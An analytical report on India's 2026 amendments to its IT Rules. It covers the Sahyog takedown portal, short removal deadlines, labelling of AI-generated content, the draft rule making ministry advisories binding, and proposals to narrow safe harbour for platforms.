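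Government agencies send many notices to platforms through Sahyog, an online portal that has operated since October 2024. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, manages it. In March 2024, the central government authorised the centre to send notices under section 79(3)(b). By April 2026, 524 intermediaries had joined the portal, according to a home ministry affidavit summarised in the Gujarat High Court's *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State Of Gujarat & Others* (2026). More than 16,000 police stations could also use it to request data from platforms.

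In the Gujarat case, the home ministry told the court that MeitY was mainly responsible for policy on intermediaries, while its own role was to help the police deal with cybercrime.

On 4 February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani asked the Bombay High Court to halt Sahyog and stop officials from using the amended Rule 3(1)(d). They argued that thousands of officers could order removals without the notice, hearing and reasoned order expected for blocking orders under section 69A, according to Particle.news' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal*. Officers have had to give reasons since November 2025, which weakens that part of the complaint but doesn't address the lack of hearings.

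X had already lost a similar argument in the Karnataka High Court, which dismissed its challenge to Sahyog in September 2025. X appealed.

The government of Gujarat made the opposite complaint in its own affidavit to the High Court, saying that platforms delayed, asked repeatedly for more information and sometimes said they could not find a link that still worked. It wanted a power to have content blocked at once, with a hearing within a month. It also wanted deepfake videos to be subject to takedown whether or not they carried an "AI Generated" disclaimer.

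### Objections and replies

Platforms and digital rights groups objected most to the three-hour limit. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, said in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026) that short deadlines and severe liability would push platforms to comply at once even in borderline cases. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that intermediaries would become "rapid fire censors", in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT rules violate digital rights* (2026). Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy doubted that automated tools could judge Indian languages and contexts reliably, and said the effect on smaller companies was unclear. The Broadband India Forum, whose members include Meta and Google, said internal checks might make a two- or three-hour deadline unworkable.

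Abhishek Singh defended the rule for MeitY. He was an Additional Secretary and ran the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI development programme. He argued that after 36 hours "the damage is done", and pointed to sexualised images of women and minors made with Grok, the chatbot built into X. After the government sent X a notice about the images in January 2026, X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

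Singh also said removal could be instant, because platforms already take down copyrighted cricket clips without waiting for a complaint. His argument about harm is persuasive for intimate images, where every hour matters and the content is usually easy to recognise. The comparison with copyright is less convincing, because copyright software looks for matches with a recording that the owner has supplied. The same method can catch new copies of a known deepfake, but it cannot establish whether a new political post is unlawful.

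The deadline may be more achievable than the trade bodies suggested. One industry expert told ThePrint that it was "doable" and that platforms already met similar deadlines when the Election Commission sent orders during campaigns. But being able to remove a link quickly does not help a platform decide whether the officer is right.

Satire is a related problem, because none of the exclusions mentions it. The ban on false depictions covers only those likely to deceive, which should protect an obvious joke, but someone at the platform has to recognise the joke within hours. Courts may not protect satire much better. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of AI-generated videos and images of Delhi's chief minister, and said that political satire could not inflict an "irreparable wound" on a person's dignity, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated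 videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026).

Labels are least effective against the people most likely to do harm. Waghre pointed out that these people will not label their own content, so platforms have to find it with unreliable detection technology. The rule forbids intermediaries from helping users remove labels and metadata, but users can still remove them with other software, as Meta had told the deepfake committee. In August Prasada listed government-backed research on detection, including a project on fake voices at IIT Kharagpur, a leading Indian engineering institute. Such research may help eventually, but the duty to verify users' declarations already applies.

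Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries only for third parties' information, but a company whose model generates a video is arguably making the content itself. If such a company never had safe harbour for its output, the threat of losing it would do little to enforce the labelling rule.

One route to immunity under section 79 requires an intermediary not to "select or modify the information contained in the transmission". A platform that screens uploads could appear to be selecting them. MeitY therefore wrote into the rule that removing content in compliance with it, including by automated means, does not breach that condition. This reassures platforms, but a court might hold that only Parliament can relax a condition in the Act.

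### Challenges to automated removal and evidence of compliance

The February amendment also rewrote Rule 4(4), which previously required large social media platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain unlawful content. They now have to use reasonable and appropriate tools. The change attracted less attention than the three-hour limit, but by November it was being challenged in court on constitutional grounds.

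On 19 November 2026 the Delhi High Court issued notice on a petition by the legal news outlet LiveLaw (2026), which wanted two Instagram videos restored and objected to mandatory automated blocking. The videos reported on Supreme Court proceedings, and users in India could no longer see them. Issuing notice means asking the other side to respond, not ruling on the merits.

Six days later, *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported that the youth wing of the opposition Congress party had challenged the validity of Rule 4(4). The petition alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts, according to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026). If this is true, it is a serious example of over-removal. The petitioners would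 still need to show that the rule caused it, since a platform can also choose badly designed filters for its own reasons.

There is little evidence on compliance since February. The most detailed figures, in the home ministry's affidavit in Gujarat, concern a single platform that had not fully joined Sahyog. The platform received 94 notices between 2024 and early 2026 and formally answered 13. The ministry called this a breach of the amended rules, but 93 of the notices dated from 2024 or 2025, before the amendment. The platform had also disabled 864 of the 1,160 links in the notices, or about three-quarters, so its reply rate is a poor measure of how much it removed.

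People depicted in deepfakes have also kept going to court. In September 2026, a woman complained about an AI-generated image showing her with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the Delhi High Court gave Meta 24 hours to remove the content, according to Prokerala's *Delhi HC directs Meta to remove deepfake image of woman* (2026). By then, the general limit for obeying a court order was three hours.

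## The 2026 proposals to make advisories binding and narrow platform immunity

On 30 March 2026, less than two months after the labelling rule, MeitY published another draft amendment to the IT Rules. Its main provision, a new Rule 3(4), would oblige intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories or risk losing their safe harbour. The ministry would no longer have to argue, as it did in 2024, that its advisories only described existing duties. By November, officials were also discussing a much larger change, removing safe harbour from platforms that rank posts by algorithm.

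### The draft of 30 March

The draft in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) has a CyberLaws file number and the name of Joint Secretary Ajit Kumar. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural in nature" and asked for comments by 14 April. It added the change to labels three weeks later.

| Rule | Present position | Proposed change |
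|---|---|---|
| 3(1)(g) and 3(1)(h) | Platforms keep removed content and users' registration details for 180 days | The same, without affecting longer periods under other laws |
| 3(3)(a)(ii) | Labels on AI-generated visuals must be prominent | Labels must stay clearly visible throughout |
| 3(4) | No such rule | Compliance with MeitY's written advisories, directions and guidelines becomes part of due diligence |
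| 8(1) | Oversight of news content applies mainly to publishers | Parts of it extend to ordinary users' posts about news |
| 14 | A committee of officials hears complaints about publishers | The committee also hears matters that the ministry refers to it |

Under Rule 3(4), an advisory would have to be in writing, cite its legal basis, say whom it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. It would also have to concern a requirement already in Part II of the Rules. The letter of 1 March 2024 would probably not have met these conditions, since nothing in Part II required a company to get permission for an AI model.

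But the ministry would be the first to judge whether its own advisory met them. A platform that disagreed would have to disobey and hope a court later sided with it. The draft does not require MeitY to publish an advisory or consult anyone before issuing it.

The change to data retention is smaller than some critics suggested. The Rules already set a minimum of 180 days, although Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), from an international forum on technology and human rights, objects that the draft introduces it. SFLC.in (2026), an Indian digital rights organisation, more accurately says that platforms might have to keep data even longer under other laws, which could weaken users' right to have it erased under the data protection Act of 2023.

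The provisions on news could affect far more people. The Rules define news and current affairs content to include analysis of recent political, economic or cultural events, so an ordinary post about a budget or an election could qualify. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting would oversee such posts, and the government could refer them to the Inter-Departmental Committee (see table) without waiting for a complaint.

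### A label throughout the video

On 21 April, MeitY proposed replacing the requirement that a label have "prominent visibility" with one for "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content's duration (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). ThePrint pointed out that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The change concerns visual displays, so a podcast would not have to repeat its spoken notice.

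A continuous label has an advantage over an opening notice because people often take short clips from longer videos, and a clip can leave out the opening. Anyone determined to deceive could still remove the label, so SFLC.in asked the ministry to specify technical standards, such as C2PA, which records where a file came from and how it has changed.

MeitY had already moved the deadline for comments from 14 to 29 April. It then extended the deadline to 7 May so that people could respond to the new proposal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2026). The public therefore had 38 days to consider the original draft but only 16 to consider the label proposal.

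### Two meetings on 7 April

S. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, chaired a closed meeting with industry that lasted about 50 minutes. Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat, ShareChat, the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum and two policy organisations sent representatives, according to ThePrint's *Stakeholders flag concerns over amendments to IT Rules* (2026). An official from the broadcasting ministry also attended. Press accounts do not name anyone from the cyber law group.

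The companies asked whether they could now lose their safe harbour for ignoring any written direction from MeitY. Krishnan replied that section 79(2)(c) of the IT Act already required them to follow the government's due diligence guidelines, and that those guidelines would include directions. When they complained that the draft blurred the differences between users, intermediaries and publishers, he suggested that the ministry might revisit the point.

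Nobody explained which "matters" the government could refer to the committee. The broadcasting official said only that the existing process would continue. Near the end, someone suggested that the code of ethics for publishers should not apply to individuals. Krishnan answered that the power to comment on news "comes with a certain responsibility", which one participant took to mean that the code would apply.

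The industry also asked to be consulted before any future advisory. Krishnan said the ministry usually consulted, except in emergencies, according to The Week's *Meity meets platforms advocacy groups on draft IT rules tweaks* (2026). The March 2024 letter on AI models seems to have been an exception.

A meeting with civil society followed immediately. The Internet Freedom Foundation, whose founder Apar Gupta attended, counted only three or four organisations in the room and noted that business representatives were there too, according to The Federal's *Activists slam MeitY’s IT Rules consultation with ‘spare’ civil society participation*. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the international group Access Now and Nikhil Pahwa, editor of the technology policy publication MediaNama, also attended.

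Pahwa said afterwards that the ministry had treated the meeting as a "compliance exercise" and had no intention of answering questions. He told Krishnan that the Rules had become "an infrastructure for mass censorship", with no transparency about removals and no remedy for people whose posts disappeared. He also complained that the ministry had allowed 15 days for comments when government policy called for 30. Later extensions brought the comment period to at least 30 days for most of the draft, but not for the label.

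The Foundation demanded that the ministry withdraw the entire draft. It said that more than 600 people had sent objections using its template, and that the changes Krishnan had offered, such as an index of advisories and clearer definitions, would not make the draft legal. In an earlier statement carried by NewsClick (2026), it had argued that the government should pursue these aims through an Act of Parliament.

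### Krishnan's defence

Krishnan told reporters that day that three groups had asked for the changes. Law enforcement agencies wanted data preserved, intermediaries wanted to know whether advisories were binding, and the broadcasting ministry wanted control over news content. "We are basically only the technology guys," he said, as quoted in ThePrint's *MeitY secretary says every social media user posting on current affairs* (2026). By this account, the broadcasting ministry bears much of the responsibility for the most contentious part of the draft, although a MeitY official's name is on it. The intermediaries' request for clarity does not show that they wanted advisories to be binding.

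He insisted that the government was gaining no new power to block content. According to Lokmat Times' *Centre moves to tighten IT rules* (2026), he called it "a myth" that officials would remove posts for criticising the government. He added that social media companies were businesses and that the Constitution allows reasonable restrictions on speech.

Krishnan's assurance is hard to assess because the government publishes so little about what it removes. He spoke after weeks of removals that had affected satirists and political commentators, and he denied that satire was the target. Even if no official intended to suppress criticism, a platform could delete lawful criticism to protect its immunity. SFLC.in and the Global Network Initiative based much of their case on this risk.

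He acknowledged that there was "no denying" that the boundary of news was a grey area. In his view, a post about enjoying an AI summit would not count as news, but a report meant to inform the public about the same summit might. He also accepted that the Inter-Departmental Committee could hear from a platform without hearing from the user who had written the post.

Krishnan's most important legal claim was that Rule 3(4) only clarified a duty that had "always existed". But his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said in March 2024 that an advisory was not binding. The ministry would also have had little need for the new rule if advisories already had the force Krishnan described.

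Krishnan promised to compile the existing advisories into one document and remove anything inconsistent. That would help companies, which must now piece together their obligations from many letters. It could also revive old advisories, because the draft does not say whether Rule 3(4) covers letters that MeitY issued before the rule. Krishnan said the question of retrospective effect "doesn't arise", but that follows only if the duty already existed.

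### Can a rule give advisories legal force?

Section 79(2)(c) makes immunity depend on due diligence and on observing "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe in this behalf". The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules made under it, and section 87(2)(zg), which the draft cites as a source of its authority, lists these guidelines among the subjects on which the government may make rules. Section 79(2)(c) therefore supports Krishnan only when the guidelines appear in rules.

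MeitY could reply that Rule 3(4) would itself be a rule, that it would go before Parliament, and that later advisories would take their legal force from it. Indian courts allow officials to work out the details of a rule, but they generally do not let a body with delegated law-making power pass it on unless the parent Act permits this. Here the power would stay within the central government, but the government could create duties without the gazette notification and parliamentary scrutiny that the Act requires. It is doubtful that a rule can remove those safeguards.

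Whether a court upheld an advisory would depend largely on what it demanded. If MeitY specified a common format for the metadata that AI-generated videos must already carry, a court would probably accept this as filling in the details of an existing duty. If MeitY repeated its 2024 demand that AI services permit no "bias or discrimination", a court could find that the advisory went beyond Rule 3(4), or that Rule 3(4) went beyond the Act, because the Rules contain no such general duty.

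SFLC.in also makes a constitutional argument. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala*, the Supreme Court held that executive instructions without statutory force are not "law" that can restrict free speech. MeitY would answer that Rule 3(4) supplies the statutory force, but that depends on whether the Act allows the rule.

SFLC.in also relies on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the Supreme Court held that a platform has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content only through a court order or government notification. It fears that advisories would lower this standard. That objection is weaker, because the draft keeps the takedown procedure in Rule 3(1)(d) and requires advisories to be consistent with it. An advisory on a whole category of posts could still pressure platforms before any notice arrived. The Global Network Initiative warned that companies would treat an administrative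 preference like a lawful order.

SFLC.in's *Event Note* (2026) describes a roundtable on 24 April where lawyers, journalists and platform representatives discussed the same problem. One participant saw a move from a law-based system to a "direction-based" one. Others argued against making advisories enforceable, citing the AI advisory that the ministry had quickly rolled back. If Rule 3(4) had been in force in March 2024, companies might have had to redesign their products to meet a demand that lasted two weeks.

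### The fact-check ruling

The closest precedent is the dispute over MeitY's April 2023 amendment to the IT Rules. It required intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing information about the central government's business that an official fact-checking unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules 2021* (2023) had warned that if an executive body could have content removed without safeguards, legitimate criticism of the government might be removed too.

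The comedian Kunal Kamra, who later challenged the Sahyog portal, was among those who contested the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The two judges hearing the case disagreed with each other in January 2024. In September a third judge sided with the challengers, finding that the amendment violated the rights to equality and free speech, used vague terms and went beyond the IT Act. The court then struck it down.

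The government had argued that a platform could leave a flagged post up and defend it in court, losing only its immunity. The court did not accept that this made the rule harmless. MeitY could make the same argument for Rule 3(4), which would also rely on the threat of lost immunity. The ruling also shows that a rule can refer to section 79 and still exceed the Act.

The fact-check amendment let the government decide what was true about itself, whereas Rule 3(4) does not single out a kind of speech and expressly requires consistency with the Act. A court might therefore uphold the new rule and strike down only particular advisories. The government's appeal against the fact-check precedent was also still pending in the Supreme Court when SFLC.in wrote its comments on the 2026 draft.

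### After the consultation

By July, Krishnan was publicly considering a dedicated law on AI, a more ambitious step than another amendment. Kumar reports that Krishnan told an industry cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right".

MeitY did not abandon Rule 3(4). In August, an unnamed official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify it separately, which would allow it to proceed without the provisions on news. There is no sign that MeitY had notified it separately by early December.

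In the meantime, MeitY continued to issue advisories. In October protesters demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, and SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) described a crackdown on dissent on social media. On 8 October MeitY wrote to the large platforms about protest-related content that was false, manipulated or out of context. According to an unnamed official source cited in Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026), the ministry told the platforms to prioritise complaints from authorised government bodies and to label synthetic content, especially content presented as showing the protests.

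The request for labels largely repeated the February rule and had an obvious purpose, since a fabricated video of police violence could inflame a crowd. But Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reported that the ministry also asked for added context and public awareness campaigns. During protests against a senior public official, a platform would have had to decide within days whether Rule 3(4) made such requests conditions of its immunity.

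Later that month a senior MeitY official, again unnamed, said the ministry was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). That could well be true of takedown notices, which many other agencies send through Sahyog. But MeitY is still responsible for the rule behind those notices, and it can also issue blocking orders itself. Krishnan had said in April that the "overall power under Section 79 still lies with us".

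### Safe harbour for platforms that rank posts

In November a senior government official said a platform using algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts was no longer "just a pipeline" and should not have blanket immunity. Only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep it. A second official asked who should be responsible if an algorithm showed explicit material to a child. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) named neither official, and MeitY did not respond to its questions.

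The discussions were preliminary. The officials accepted that the change would require Parliament to amend the IT Act. They promised to hold consultations first. Their proposal revived the doubt Rajeev Chandrasekhar had raised about safe harbour in 2023, when he was promoting the Digital India Act.

The officials had a reasonable point that a company bears some responsibility when it pushes a defamatory deepfake to a million people, because it has done more than store it. But almost every large social media service ranks posts, so a test based on ranking would remove immunity from nearly all of them. The test would also cover filtering spam and abuse, because that is a form of suppression. The February rule requires large platforms to use automated tools against unlawful content, so a platform could lose its immunity for following that rule.

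The proposal would also undermine Rule 3(4). The labelling rule and the proposed duty to follow advisories both rely mainly on the threat of losing safe harbour, which would have little effect on a platform that had already lost it. Parliament would probably have to replace that threat with direct penalties or keep safe harbour conditional, as it is now.

One of the officials also wanted to let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves, saying that most such removals currently required a police complaint or court order. The Rules already let people complain to platforms directly about this material, and since February platforms have had two hours to act on these complaints. Either the official was mistaken or the existing procedure works badly enough that people still go to the police.

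### Telling users about takedowns

A MeitY advisory partly addressed Pahwa's complaint about transparency. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that the advisory had called on platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. Users who know which law a post supposedly broke have a much better chance of challenging its removal. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

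Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The total does not show how many items were AI-generated or how many were lawful. Automated blocking of copies may account for part of the rise.

Rule 3(4) was apparently still not in force, so platforms could treat this advisory as a request too. The rule, which critics opposed, might have given users a firmer claim to an explanation, but MeitY could provide the same right by writing it directly into the IT Rules.
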